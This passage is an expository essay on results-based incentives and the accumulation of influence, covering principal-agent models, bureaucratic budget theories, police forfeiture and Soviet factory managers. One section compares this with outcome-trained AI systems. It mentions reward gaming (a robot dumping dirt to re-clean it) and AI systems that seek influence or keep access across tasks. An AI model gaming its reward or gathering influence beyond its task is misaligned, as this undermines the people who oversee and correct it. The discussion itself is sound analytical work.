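# Results-based incentives and the accumulation of influence in human organizations

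## What results-based incentives are and how they can reward influence

Results-based incentives are rewards that depend on a measured outcome and not on how it was achieved, such as sales commissions and bonuses for meeting production targets. People who delegate work use them because they often cannot watch the work being done. The managers, agencies and firms that earn these rewards sometimes also gain bigger budgets, more staff, information that their superiors lack, and jobs that are hard to take away from them. The rewards may not cause this growth, since many of the classic theorists blamed it on the absence of pay for results. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, because developers train AI systems by rewarding outcomes.

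The economist Stephen Ross gave the standard definition of the relationship in 1973: one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, in some domain of decisions. (Computer scientists also call software that acts on its own an agent. The full phrase "AI agent" keeps that sense apart.)

Suppose a company owns several warehouses and hires a manager to run one of them. Head office is the principal and the manager is the agent. Head office can count the orders that leave the building, but it cannot see how hard she works or what she neglects, and a bad month may be her fault or a late supplier's. Economists call this hidden action. CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, a textbook chapter, also applies the term to actions that a principal may see but could not prove in court. The manager also has hidden information, meaning she knows things that head office does not, such as how many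 people the site really needs. This matters most when her budget depends on what she tells head office.

Bengt Holmström, who later won a Nobel prize for work on incentives, encountered hidden information in his first job. Holmström (2016) recalls in *Pay For Performance and Beyond* that the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom sent him to its factories to collect data for a planning model that would guide investment. The factory staff were suspicious and wanted to know which numbers to feed into the model so that their own plans would get enough money. After some months, he concluded that the whole project was misguided.

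Those factories wanted something close to influence, which here means control over money, staff, information, permissions or decisions that someone can use beyond the task at hand. The warehouse manager needs a forklift to ship orders, but having one gives her almost no influence. Ten spare workers do give her influence if she can lend them to other sites in return for favours. So does a stock system that only she understands, because it makes her hard to remove, which economists call entrenchment.

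### Why strong pay on one task can do harm

In the simplest model of pay for results the agent has a single task. She chooses an effort *e*, and the principal observes a result *x* = *e* + *ε*, where *ε* is luck or measurement error. Her pay is α*x* + β: a fixed wage β plus a share α of the result. She works up to the point where a little more effort would cost her exactly α. A higher share therefore buys more effort, but it also loads more of the luck onto her, and a person who dislikes risk must receive compensation for that. Holmström gives the best share as

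α* = 1 / (1 + *r*σ²*c*″)

where *r* is her dislike of risk, σ² the variance of the noise, and *c*″ the rate at which extra effort becomes more costly to her. If *r* and *c*″ are both 1, a variance of 1 gives a share of one half and a variance of 3 gives one quarter. By this formula a perfectly measured task (σ² = 0) should carry the full share, α = 1.

Most employees, however, receive a fixed wage, even in jobs where good measures of output exist. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained this with a model in which the agent has more than one task. Suppose the warehouse manager divides her hours between shipping orders, which head office can count, and maintaining the machines, which it cannot measure. An hour of either task takes her the same effort. If she is paid even slightly for shipping and nothing for maintenance, she will spend every hour on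 shipping. To get both done, head office would have to pay the same rate for each, and because it cannot measure maintenance, that rate has to be zero.

A fixed wage then works better than any bonus, even if the agent does not dislike risk, provided three conditions hold. The job must be worth nothing without the neglected task. The tasks must compete for the same attention. And the agent must be willing to do a fair amount of work without a bonus, in which case she doesn't mind how she splits her hours and will follow instructions. If the tasks instead make each other easier, paying for the measurable one becomes more attractive. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example was the American dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, where critics feared that teaching basic skills would crowd out curiosity and clear writing.

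They also considered a task that builds up an asset whose value lasts beyond the current year and is hard to measure. If the principal owns the asset, incentives for current output should be weak, or the agent will run the asset down. They should be strong if the agent owns it, because she may otherwise put too much effort into the asset and produce too little. Fast-food chains fit this pattern. Franchisees, who own their outlets, kept at least 90 per cent of sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned outlets typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit. This is consistent with the model but only weak evidence for it, since franchisees differ from salaried managers in other ways.

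Influence resembles an asset that the agent owns, though Holmstrom and Milgrom did not have it in mind here. The manager's allies are hers, and so is her position as the only person who understands the stock system. On that reading, stronger pay for results should lead her to spend less effort building influence and more shipping orders, contrary to what the popular complaint about bonuses suggests.

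Long before this model existed, the management scholar Steven Kerr collected examples of what it describes. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, updated a catalogue he first published in 1975. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but reward publications. An insurance company judged the accuracy of its claims staff partly by the letters of complaint it received. Customers complained about underpayments but not about overpayments, so new staff soon learned to pay when in doubt. Kerr's examples are anecdotes without a comparison group, and not everyone accepts that they show folly. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, so a reward that looks inconsistent may be deliberate. Kerr himself acknowledged that some of the people giving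 the rewards might be getting exactly what they wanted.

### Gaming a measure and gathering influence

Most of the well-known failures of results-based pay involve gaming, meaning that someone raises the score without doing the work it is supposed to measure. At the American bank Wells Fargo, managers under daily sales targets opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. In Atlanta, investigators found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 competency test. Holmström describes gaming with a measure that adds up two activities, only one of which the principal values. The more strongly the principal rewards the measure, the more of the worthless activity people do along with the useful one. Machines can in principle game a measure too. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats an example from a textbook, in which a vacuum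 robot earns a reward for each bit of dirt it cleans up, so its best plan is to dump the dirt and clean it up again.

None of this is influence. The robot controls no more of the house than before, and a fake bank account is useless once the bank stops counting accounts. A rough test is to imagine that the principal drops the measure tomorrow and ask whether the agent still controls something it can use. Ten spare workers pass this test. Gaming a target can also bring influence, as when somebody cheats and wins a promotion, but evidence that people game their targets is not by itself evidence that they accumulate power.

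There are three routes by which a reward can lead to influence.

- Influence may itself be rewarded: the warehouse manager's salary grade rises with the number of people under her, so she hires.
- Influence may help produce the result: she cultivates the colleague who allocates delivery vans, her orders leave sooner, and her bonus goes up.
- Influence may come through past results: after three record years she lets head office know that she will leave unless it stops auditing her stock.

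These mechanisms are easy to confuse because they all produce a powerful manager, but they call for different remedies. A company can stop tying salary to headcount without changing any bonuses. Preventing allies from being useful is harder, and a successful manager keeps her bargaining power even if she loses her bonus.

Kerr's list of "common management reward follies" includes firms that hope for downsizing but reward managers for adding staff, budget and Hay points (a scale on which companies grade the size of jobs). He also cites government budgets that depend on last year's spending, with the proverb "to those who spend shall more be given". In both cases the reward is for size, so the examples are good evidence that people accumulate what they are rewarded for accumulating, but they don't show that rewarding results has the same effect.

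### An hour of production or an hour of influence

An invented example shows when gaining influence is worthwhile for a manager paid only for results. An hour she spends on production adds 1 unit to this year's result. An hour she spends securing staff or allies adds nothing this year but 0.4 units in each later year. She earns the same for every unit and cares as much about next year's pay as about this year's.

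If two later years count, an hour spent gathering allies brings in 0.8 units, so she does better to produce. With three, it brings in 1.2 units and becomes the better choice. The break-even point is two and a half years. Gathering allies is therefore worthwhile only if the gains last long enough and somebody still pays her for them. Even a small risk of losing the gains can change her choice. Suppose that each year carries a one-in-ten chance that they vanish for good, because the ally leaves or head office reorganizes. Three years of influence are then worth only about 0.98 units, and she needs a fourth year, which raises the total to 1.24, before gathering allies is the better choice.

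The size of the bonus doesn't affect her choice here, because doubling the pay per unit doubles the return to both production and influence. It does matter if she also values influence directly, for the security or standing it brings. Suppose this direct value is 0.1 per hour and the pay per unit is α. With two later years, an hour spent on production is worth α to her and an hour spent on influence is worth 0.8α + 0.1. The two are equal when α is 0.5, so raising the pay above that level makes her switch from building influence to production. With three later years, influence is worth 1.2α + 0.1, which is more than α at every level of pay, and a bigger bonus widens the gap. The theorists who blamed empire-building on weak incentives and the critics who blame strong ones could therefore both be right, about jobs with different horizons.

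### Training an AI system on outcomes

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, which developers first set by training it to predict text. Outcome-based reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes later. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a fault in some software, and may take dozens of steps, such as reading files, changing code and running it. At the end, a grader or an automatic check assigns a score, perhaps 1 if the software now passes its tests and 0 if it does not. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the kind of behaviour that preceded high scores more likely. After many attempts, the model is usually much better at earning the score. Developers don't have to specify how to do the task, and the score, like a bonus on orders shipped, need not depend on the method.

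One such attempt, from the starting state to the score, is called an episode. Developers normally reset the environment after each episode, restoring the original files and permissions. Unlike the warehouse manager, who keeps her allies from one year to the next, the model keeps nothing it gathered during an episode, and only the adjustment to its numbers carries over. Gaining extra access or resources can therefore be rewarded only if it raises the score before the same episode ends. A short episode leaves little room for that, and a long one considerably more. Training can, however, leave behind a disposition, which is a tendency to act in a certain way that persists when the reward that formed it is absent.

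The researcher Paul Christiano has compared influence-seeking AI systems with bureaucrats and firms, but evidence about people may not apply to AI agents trained with results-based incentives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite Kerr and the economics of principals and agents, but they argue that people bring their own desires to a job, whereas an artificial agent goes wrong only because its builder cannot fully specify the right reward. That seems a fair description of a machine that maximizes a reward function someone has written down. It fits a trained model less well, because training strengthens whatever behaviour happened to score well, and the resulting model need not pursue either the score or what its builder intended.

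Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, think that employers and AI developers differ less than they seem to. An employer can do little about a worker's dislike of hard work, so she uses incentives to get round it, while an AI developer tries to supply the goals directly. But human principals such as parents and military leaders also shape goals, and programmers also have to work round what they cannot change. If they are right, the most relevant human evidence concerns incentives that changed the people under them. A manager who hoards staff because the pay scale favours large departments, and stops when the scale changes, was just responding to the pay scale. One who keeps hoarding in a new post, where it earns her nothing, is closer to a trained model.

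The evidence would also have to separate pay for results from pay for size, ideally by comparing similar agents with and without the results-based reward, and show that the influence increased the agent's reward within the period that the reward covered. A chief executive who spends a decade using good results to secure a compliant board relies on memory, reputation and the chance to renegotiate. An AI agent whose environment resets after every episode has none of these during training, though it may acquire some if its operators later let it keep its files, credentials and contacts between tasks.

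## Government agencies and their budgets

A legislature usually gives a government agency a lump sum each year, and the head of the agency seldom earns a bonus for what it achieves. The best-known theory of why officials gather resources is about these agency heads. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, Niskanen (1968), then an economist at the Institute for Defense Analyses, assumed that they seek the largest total budget they can get. His example of a pure agency was the US Department of Defense, which exchanges its whole output for a single budget.

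An official might want a higher salary, perquisites, a public reputation, power, patronage, or an easier time running or changing the agency. Niskanen argued that all of these rise with the budget. He thought this held even for officials who care little about money and want to make changes in the public interest. He said that the most distinguished public servants of recent years had substantially increased their budgets.

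In this theory, the official gains from the size of what she controls, not from bonuses for results. Kerr's examples of firms that reward headcount also concern rewards for size.

### How an agency could take the whole surplus

Suppose a city council pays a roads department to resurface streets. The council cares most about the worst streets, so each further mile is worth less to it than the one before. Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, write the theory with two curves. The most that the council would pay for *Q* miles is

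B = a*Q* − b*Q*²

and the least that those miles could cost is

C = c*Q* + d*Q*²

Let a = 100, b = 1, c = 40 and d = 1, with money in thousands of dollars. The council's net gain, B − C = 60*Q* − 2*Q*², is largest at 15 miles. The council values those 15 miles at 1,275 and they cost 825, so its net gain could be 450.

The head of the department wants the largest budget, B, that still covers the cost, C. B peaks at 50 miles, but the council would pay only 2,500 for that much work, and it would cost 4,500. The most she can deliver is 30 miles, where the two curves meet (60*Q* = 2*Q*²). The budget and the cost are then both 2,100. The council pays exactly what the work is worth to it, so its gain of 450 has disappeared.

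This department provides too many miles of road. An auditor would find nothing wrong, because the department spends every dollar on the roads and provides them at the lowest possible cost. But the thirtieth mile costs about 100 and is worth only about 40 to the council, and the losses on miles like it cancel the council's gains on the first fifteen.

When the work is cheaper, the department wastes money. If every mile costs a flat 40 (d = 0), the department can reach the 50 miles at which its budget peaks. It receives 2,500 and needs only 2,000, which leaves 500 for staff it could do without. Niskanen pointed out that an official in this position has no reason to find out the lowest cost, let alone reveal it. He also expected agencies to spend a good deal of time promoting demand for their work, with help from the people who supply them. Road workers and asphalt firms earn more from 30 miles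 than from 15, so they are natural allies of the department.

The result depends on three assumptions about the council. First, it does not know what the work costs. If it did, it would offer 825 for 15 miles and refuse to pay more. Second, it must choose between 30 miles for 2,100 and no resurfacing at all. Third, it lets the department see how much it would pay for any quantity, and then does not bargain or look for another supplier.

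The assumption of a take-it-or-leave-it offer is important. If refusing the offer meant repeating last year's arrangement of 15 miles for 825, the council could keep its 450 by saying no, and the department would have nothing better to offer. Some American school boards come closer to the original assumption, because local voters can only accept the board's spending proposal or fall back on a preset amount. Conybeare (1984), in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, reports that Romer and Rosenthal's study of such votes found higher spending than competition would produce, particularly where the fallback was below what the typical voter wanted.

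### Niskanen's remedies and his change of mind

Niskanen proposed three changes. Legislatures could let agencies compete for each other's work and move money towards those that performed well. They could contract the work out to private firms. Or they could set the salaries of the top 5 per cent of an agency's staff so that, for a given output, pay fell as the agency's budget rose.

That last proposal is a results-based incentive. The council would fix the number of miles, and the head of the roads department would earn more by delivering them for less. Pay for results is therefore a cure in the classic theory of bureaucratic expansion. Niskanen acknowledged that it would need more precise measures of output than governments had. Holmstrom and Milgrom's later work on neglected tasks shows why this is a serious problem. A department head who is paid to save money on 15 miles can use thinner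 asphalt, and nobody may notice for years.

Reformers at the time were mostly merging agencies that did similar work. Niskanen thought these mergers would reduce competition and raise budgets. In 1975 he tested this on American agencies' budgets and, according to Conybeare, found that some merged agencies received more than they would have separately. This fits the theory, although a legislature might also merge agencies in a field where it already plans to spend more.

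The same 1975 article revised the assumption about what the official wants. According to the summary *Niskanen* on Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' notes, she now pursues goals that depend on the discretionary budget, the difference between what the legislature gives her and what the output costs. The economist David Friedman independently made the same correction in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*. In his example, most people would rather be Bernie, an official with a budget of $1 million and no duties, than Abe, who has $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms.

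If the head of the roads department instead wants the largest difference between budget and cost, she offers 15 miles, which is the efficient quantity. She charges the council the full 1,275 that it would be willing to pay and keeps 450 to spend as she likes. The council gains nothing in either version. In the first, the surplus goes into roads that the council would not have chosen, while in the second, the department head controls it.

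A department head gains influence only from the money left over after paying for the work her department must do. If the department has 2,100 to spend and must build roads that cost 2,100, she has little freedom. Total budgets are therefore a poor measure of an agency's influence, but most tests of the theory examine total budgets or the size of the workforce.

### What a sponsor can do in return

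Researchers call whoever pays for an agency its sponsor. The political scientists Miller and Moe thought the sponsor in the original theory behaved oddly. That sponsor gives the agency a complete list of what it would pay and lets the agency choose, whereas real legislatures make the final decision themselves. In Miller and Moe's version, the council pays a flat price per mile and decides how many miles to buy. The outcome depends on who has to reveal information first.

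If the council first reveals how many miles it would buy at each price, the department considers the prices at which it could deliver those miles and picks the one that brings in the most money. That price is 60 per mile, so the council buys 20 miles for 1,200 and comes out 400 ahead.

If the council keeps this to itself, the department must first state how many miles it would deliver at each price. Because it wants a large budget, its best answer is always the greatest number of miles the money will cover, and that answer reveals its true costs. The council then chooses 15 miles at 55 each and keeps the whole 450. The head of the department still wants money as much as before, but she supplies the efficient amount at cost.

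Miller and Moe also compared the agency with a private contractor who keeps the profit. For the roads example, their formulas give the following results.

| Arrangement | Miles | Council pays | Least cost | Council's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-it-or-leave-it offer, official wants a large budget | 30 | 2,100 | 2,100 | 0 |
| Take-it-or-leave-it offer, official wants spare money | 15 | 1,275 | 825 | 0 |
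| Flat price, agency, council reveals its demand | 20 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 400 |
| Flat price, agency, council conceals its demand | 15 | 825 | 825 | 450 |
| Flat price, contractor, council reveals its demand | 10 | 800 | 500 | 100 |
| Flat price, contractor, council conceals its demand | 10 | 600 | 500 | 300 |

The contractor does too little work and charges more for each mile because he keeps the difference between price and cost. The department benefits from a larger total budget, so it spends everything it receives on roads. Contracting out, one of the original remedies, leaves this council worse off than an agency that seeks a larger budget would under the same rules.

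The choice of benchmark affects how good these outcomes look. Conybeare thinks that Miller and Moe misspecified the output of a competitive industry, and on his benchmark 20 miles would be the competitive amount, not an excess. Miller and Moe call their best case unrealistic, although no more so than the economist's ideal of perfect competition. They also assume at first that the committee overseeing the agency wants what the whole legislature wants, but committees often attract members who are keen on the service and may side with the agency. Miller and Moe see this as a reason to blame oversized government on how legislatures organize themselves.

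Conybeare describes another way for a sponsor to respond, using a rule that the economist Earl Thompson proposed in 1973. When the department offers 30 miles for 2,100, the council replies that it will pay 40 per mile, which is what the thirtieth mile is worth to it. The total of 1,200 is well below the cost, so the department has to offer fewer miles or refuse the work. The council can do this without knowing the department's costs.

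A sponsor can also bluff. *The sponsor strikes back*, a thesis on this kind of bargaining, concludes that a sponsor gets more out of an agency by understating its demand, either by deceiving the agency or by publicly committing itself to a lower figure. In the roads example, a council that convincingly claimed a value of a = 70 when the truth was 100 would get its best possible outcome, an offer of 15 miles for 825, even from a department that made take-it-or-leave-it offers. A council that has bluffed once may find it harder to bluff again.

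### What the tests found

One test uses the elasticity of the sponsor's demand. An agency that wants the largest budget should stop expanding once more output would bring in less money, which in the roads example happens at 50 miles. Up to that point, the elasticity is above one, meaning that a 1 per cent fall in the budget per mile goes with a rise of more than 1 per cent in the number of miles. Beyond 50 miles it is below one, and further growth would reduce the department's budget.

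According to Conybeare, Thomas McGuire looked for this pattern in 1981 by surveying three studies that reported 19 elasticities, and only 6 were above one. Taken literally, these results mean that most of the agencies could have had larger budgets by producing less. Conybeare found exceptions in the wider literature, including state spending on local education and on health and hospitals.

McGuire thought the results might not apply to national agencies, because most of the studies dealt with local governments, whose sponsors are better informed and more involved in budget decisions. Conybeare attributed the results to agencies' weak bargaining power. If sponsors pay a flat price, an agency that wants more money may prefer to hold output down, and the sponsor may push it to produce more. The test cannot distinguish between these possibilities. It counts against the combination of an official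 who wants a larger budget and a sponsor who is powerless, but the official could still want a larger budget as much as Niskanen supposed.

Johnson and Libecap (1989) examined the motive directly in *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat*, asking whether federal employees earn more when their agencies grow. As they later described in *Explaining the Success of Federal Employees as an Interest Group* (1994), they sampled 15,000 white-collar employees from 45 agencies in 1980 and 1985 and compared changes in pay with growth in staff, controlling for differences between individuals. Of their numerous tests, only one showed a positive and statistically significant effect, and by that estimate an agency would have to double in size to raise salaries by 4.4 per cent. The effect was no longer significant once they left out the Department of Defense.

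Civil service rules explain much of this finding. Federal white-collar staff are on a national pay scale, seniority counts heavily in promotion, and outsiders can enter at any grade, so existing staff are not guaranteed the new senior posts when an agency grows. The finding removes one of the reasons Niskanen gave for wanting a large budget, at least for ordinary employees. It is weaker evidence about agency heads, who negotiate the budgets and may care more about reputation and power than about pay.

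Johnson and Libecap argue that federal employees' unions won good pay and protection from dismissal by lobbying. In each of the three election cycles between 1985 and 1990, the political funds of five federal unions gave more to members of the House committee that dealt with the civil service than to comparable members outside it. Supervisors also reclassified jobs to higher grades, which raised the typical employee's pay by about 3 per cent more than Congress had authorized between 1980 and 1985. Federal employees became hard to remove although their agencies need not have grown, and bonuses for results played no part.

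In 1996 and 1997 the political scientist Julie Dolan surveyed members of the Senior Executive Service, the top career officials in Washington, about government spending on 15 programmes, and compared their answers with the public's. Government Executive (2002), a magazine for federal managers, reported that 47 per cent of the public but fewer than 10 per cent of the executives wanted more spending on Social Security. The executives were keener than the public on spending for only two items, the environment and foreign aid. Dolan's article, *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?* (2002), found the same restraint on issues within the executives' own departments.

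The comparison with the public is weaker evidence than it looks, since people who answer such surveys tend to want more spending on most things without considering the cost. Dolan made this point, and added that executives know more about what the government already spends. The finding that the executives did not favour their own agencies over the rest of the government is stronger evidence. Health officials, for instance, thought that public schools deserved an increase more than the health programmes they ran. But these are questionnaire answers, and an official who thinks the government spends enough on health may still fight for her own office's budget.

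Burke (2006), in *Altruism, accountability, and transparency*, studied the heads of state agencies, who are closer to the officials the theory describes. Those motivated by a broad public interest, or by being open about their budgets and programmes, aimed for less growth. Burke judged that most earlier tests had found only limited support for the idea that officials maximize their budgets.

In 1991 the political scientists André Blais and Stéphane Dion brought much of this research together in *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat*, which ends by asking whether bureaucrats do maximize budgets. The evidence in it is mixed. Blais and Dion, with Donald Blake, studied whether public employees vote for parties that favour larger government. According to Johnson and Libecap's summary, they found at best a modest tendency to support Democrats in the United States. The volume's chapter on budget statistics,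 Kiewiet's *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes* (1991), cites an older estimate by Thomas Borcherding that rising public demand accounted for only about half of the growth in the public sector. Borcherding's variables did not explain the other half, which officials may have caused but which could equally be due to legislators, suppliers or rising costs.

### Officials who prefer a smaller agency

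The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy (1985), in *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State*, kept the assumption that senior officials are self-interested but questioned whether a larger budget would serve them. His alternative account of what they want is known as bureau-shaping.

Dunleavy distinguished between the money an agency spends on itself and the money it passes on. A pensions ministry may handle billions, but nearly all of this goes straight to pensioners, and a rise in pensions does little for the people at the top of the ministry. Growth in the ministry's own staff mostly benefits the middle and lower ranks, through extra posts and promotions, while the senior officials have to argue for it. Those officials already have secure, well-paid jobs. Dunleavy thought they would put more effort into shaping the kind of work they did than into expanding the agency,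 and would prefer a small policy office close to ministers over a large organization full of routine work and public complaints. Such an official may be glad to hand thousands of clerks over to a separate agency.

Bureau-shaping theory explains why senior officials sometimes cooperate in breaking up their own departments, which Niskanen's theory has difficulty explaining. Its weakness is that the same outcome can have other causes. Elected politicians may impose a reorganization because voters like the promise of smaller government, and officials who wanted large budgets may then settle into policy work only because they lost. Telling the two theories apart would require knowing what the officials proposed before the politicians decided. Bureau-shaping may also be too easy to confirm, since almost any reorganization will suit some senior official.

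Even if Dunleavy's argument is only partly right, evidence that officials don't seek larger budgets does not show that they aren't seeking influence. An official who gives up 5,000 clerks and gains a regular place in the minister's meetings has a smaller budget but probably more influence over decisions.

### Police departments that keep what they seize

Some American police departments receive money for a measured result, the value of the property they seize. Under civil asset forfeiture, the government can take property that it connects with a crime. Freedom in the 50 States' *Asset Forfeiture* notes that the seizing agency often keeps the proceeds, and that owners typically have to go to court and prove their innocence to get their property back.

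Under this arrangement, the money goes into the department's budget rather than to the officer who made the arrest, as a bonus would. The reward for the result is therefore itself a form of influence, because the department can spend it on purposes unrelated to the case.

To encourage anti-drug policing, federal and state lawmakers allowed police to keep a substantial share of the assets they seized in drug arrests. But counties also fund the police, and they can cut a department's ordinary budget when its seizures go up. In *Finders Keepers*, a 2004 working paper published in a journal in 2007, Baicker and Jacobson studied how police and county governments responded to this incentive. They combined data on police seizures and county spending to see whether counties made such cuts.

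Baicker and Jacobson found that counties captured a significant fraction of the seized money by cutting police budgets. NBER's *Forfeiture Laws, Policing Incentives, and Local Budgets*, a digest of their paper, reports that counties were more likely to do so when their own finances were under strain. Police did seize more where they could in practice keep the money. In an invented example, a law lets a department keep $80,000 of every $100,000 it seizes, and the county then cuts the department's budget by $60,000. The department's incentive to seize is the remaining $20,000.

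The amounts are usually small. Makowsky and Graham (2021) cite an estimate by Baicker and Jacobson that state and federal seizures averaged roughly $3 per resident, with a standard deviation of $5. In an average county of 100,000 people this would be about $300,000 a year, but the large spread means some places collect far more. Fines add to the total, and for a minority of local governments the police bring in more than they cost.

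Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok (2019), in *To Serve and Collect*, studied how arrests change when a local government runs a deficit. Deficits might affect policing for many reasons, so they compared places where state law makes it easy to keep forfeited property with places where it is harder. Where it was easy, larger deficits were associated with more arrests of Black and Hispanic people for drugs, drunk driving and prostitution, and with more of the property seizures that accompany those arrests. Arrests of white people for drugs and drunk driving did not change with deficits, but their arrests for prostitution rose by a comparable amount.

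Crime alone does not easily explain the pattern, because a rise in drug use during bad times should not depend on who keeps the forfeited money. The study also found that fine and forfeiture revenue grew faster with drug arrests than with arrests for violent crime. Profitable arrests may be crowding out other police work, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict. However, states choose their own forfeiture laws, and those with generous rules may differ from the others in ways the comparison does not account for.

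The two studies seem hard to reconcile. If counties in financial trouble take more of the seized money away from the police, a department should have less reason to seize property during a deficit, yet seizures rose. Perhaps the police were trying to replace money they expected to lose. Or local politicians, as the department's sponsor, may have wanted the revenue and pressed the police to raise it. Comparisons based on deficits and state laws cannot show which happened.

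The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against forfeiture, studied equitable sharing, a programme in which local police take part in federal forfeitures and receive some of the proceeds. It found that a rise of one percentage point in local unemployment was associated with a 9 per cent increase in seizures under the programme. Departments that received more money did not solve more crimes, and drug use did not fall. The group has a stake in these conclusions, but its finding on unemployment is consistent with the academic work.

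The federal programme also complicates reform. A state can remove the reward for seizing money by ordering its police to pay forfeited money into the general budget. But the police can often avoid this rule by passing the case to a federal agency and collecting a share. According to Freedom in the 50 States, only a few states limit this practice. Changing state law alone may therefore shift seizures to the federal programme without reducing them much.

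### When agencies chase money

Whether extra money is worth pursuing depends on what the people in charge can do with it. If the council has already decided how the police must spend their ordinary funding, a seized car they can sell is worth more to them than the same amount of ordinary funding. A federal employee on a national pay scale gains almost nothing when the agency grows. The head of a pensions ministry would gain little from a rise in pensions, even if she had secured it herself.

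It also depends on whether the sponsor lets the agency keep the money. Counties that cut police budgets to offset seizures acted roughly like the council when it sets its own price per mile. They only needed to know how much cash a department had seized. Seized cash is easy to count and therefore easy to take back. Favours, expertise and friends on a legislative committee are much harder for a sponsor to offset, and the federal unions' success came from such assets.

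Agencies can get larger budgets by accepting closer supervision. Khalil, Kim and Lawarrée model an official who works under a fixed budget and may bend policy towards her own preferences. She can benefit from stricter accountability because a funder who trusts her to follow its policy will give her more to spend. An agency with a growing budget may therefore have less freedom than before, which a sponsor that looked only at spending would miss.

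The police evidence comes closest to a test of results-based incentives because it compares similar agencies with stronger and weaker rewards for the same result. Police seized more property where they could keep more of it, so the incentive increased the result it rewarded. Departments also gained influence because lawmakers paid the reward into their budgets. If lawmakers had paid officers a cash commission instead, the incentive to seize property might have been just as strong, but the department would have had no new money of its own to control.

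## Soviet factory managers and plan bonuses

Soviet factory directors were rewarded with personal pay, whereas American police departments that keep seized money are rewarded with a bigger budget. The Politburo, the committee at the top of the Communist Party, set the country's priorities. Planners turned these into quotas for ministries and regions, and the ministries divided the quotas among factories. A factory's quota, or plan, was usually a value of output in rubles at fixed prices, and the director's income and reputation depended on how actual output compared with it.

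According to figures from the American economist Joseph Berliner, cited in *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010), a director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short of the plan lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary. In individual cases the bonus was worth up to 200 per cent. The rest of the management team shared the gains when the factory met its plan, so a successful director also earned their loyalty. Repeated failure could bring a reprimand, a transfer or lasting damage to a career.

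Directors accumulated workers and steel, although their bonuses depended on output and not on how much of either they controlled. Berliner (1957) described this in *Factory and Manager in the USSR*, using interviews with émigrés. He had spent seven months among displaced Soviet citizens in Germany for a Harvard project under contract to the US Air Force. As Walder (1989) summarizes his findings in *Factory and Manager in an Era of Reform*, directors in the 1930s and 1940s hoarded plant capacity, labour and materials. They rushed production at the end of each plan period and made goods that were easy to produce instead of those customers needed. They also relied heavily on supply agents, called *tolkachi*, who used personal connections at other plants to obtain materials.

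### How far to trust the interviews

People who had left the Soviet Union and not returned may have had reasons to describe it unfavorably. Harrison adds that émigrés often knew about events only at second hand, and that the authorities let only low-level staff emigrate. This last point applies better to later informants than to people displaced by the war. Interviews like Berliner's can show that a practice existed, how it worked and why it made sense to the people involved, but they are much less useful for estimating how many factories hoarded steel, or how much.

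Other sources support the general picture. In *The Red Executive*, Granick (1961) recalled reading Soviet industrial newspapers and trade magazines and discovering that managers behaved very differently from the formal structure in Soviet textbooks. Censors chose what those newspapers printed, but their motives differed from those of the émigrés. The economist János Kornai independently reached findings like Berliner's in his doctoral research on Hungarian light industry. The three sources are unlikely to have all invented the same behaviour.

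Court and party archives later gave historians records of false output reporting. Émigrés had said that managers often counted the next month's output toward the current month's plan but rarely made up figures. After a secret 1946 decree against false reports, prosecutors charged 249 people in about four months, and the courts convicted 242. Party investigators looked into only 101 complaints of such fraud between 1943 and 1962, and upheld 88. In the late 1950s, they were taking on about 1,000 cases of all kinds each year. The small number of fraud cases could mean that serious fraud was rare, or equally that few people reported it, since colleagues and bosses commonly retaliated against whistle-blowers.

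### A reserve of steel as insurance

Suppose a director earns 1,000 rubles a month, plus 300 whenever the factory meets its plan. Steel arrives too late in one month out of five, and in those months the factory misses the plan unless it has steel in reserve. A reserve that always covered the gap would therefore earn him an extra 60 rubles a month on average. Leaving that steel idle might cost the country 500 rubles a month in goods that another factory could have made, but the director bears none of that cost, so he keeps the reserve.

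Spare workers also protect the manager when he needs to rush at the end of the month, as do friends at the steelworks who can send his order first. If the planners abolished the target, other factories would still want his steel and people would still owe him favours, so both count as influence. His knowledge of what the factory could really produce would be worth less, because nobody would use it to set a target.

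Russian speakers called such contacts *ZiS*, from the initials of the words for acquaintance and contacts, which also spelled the name of a luxury car. Contacts helped with false reports too. A supplier who claimed to have delivered goods that did not exist risked immediate exposure, because the buyer needed them to meet its own plan. The buyer therefore had to join the deception, and Harrison finds that fraud cases commonly involved a conspiracy.

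Shortage also gave suppliers power over their customers. Harrison and Kim (2006), in *Plans, Prices, and Corruption*, draw on archival research into the defence industry, where suppliers exaggerated their costs, refused to let customers check them and held up contracts until well into the year. They did this to obtain higher prices and illegal advance payments. A director who succeeded had money with no planned use, which he could spend on supply agents, extra pay for his workers, or goods from ordinary shops. This money resembled the discretionary budget in Niskanen's revised theory of bureaucracy, but Soviet directors spent a surprising amount of it on meeting the plan.

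Some of the managers' other methods only inflated reported output. Because the plan target was measured in rubles, a factory could claim that a modified product was better than the old one, raise its price and reach the target with less real output. Machinery was easy to modify, and official statistics showed its output growing by 11.2 per cent a year between 1951 and 1987, while the CIA estimated 5.6 per cent. For fuels, which change little from year to year, the official figure was 5.6 per cent and the CIA's was 5.5 per cent.

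### How a good year raised the next target

Planners used a factory's past output to set its next target. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models the resulting trade-off, in which higher output earns the factory a larger reward now but leads to more ambitious targets later. Economists call the resulting loss of incentive the ratchet effect, after a mechanism that turns in only one direction.

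A simple version uses three quantities. Let *q* be this year's target, *y* this year's output and *b* the bonus for each unit above target. The planners then set

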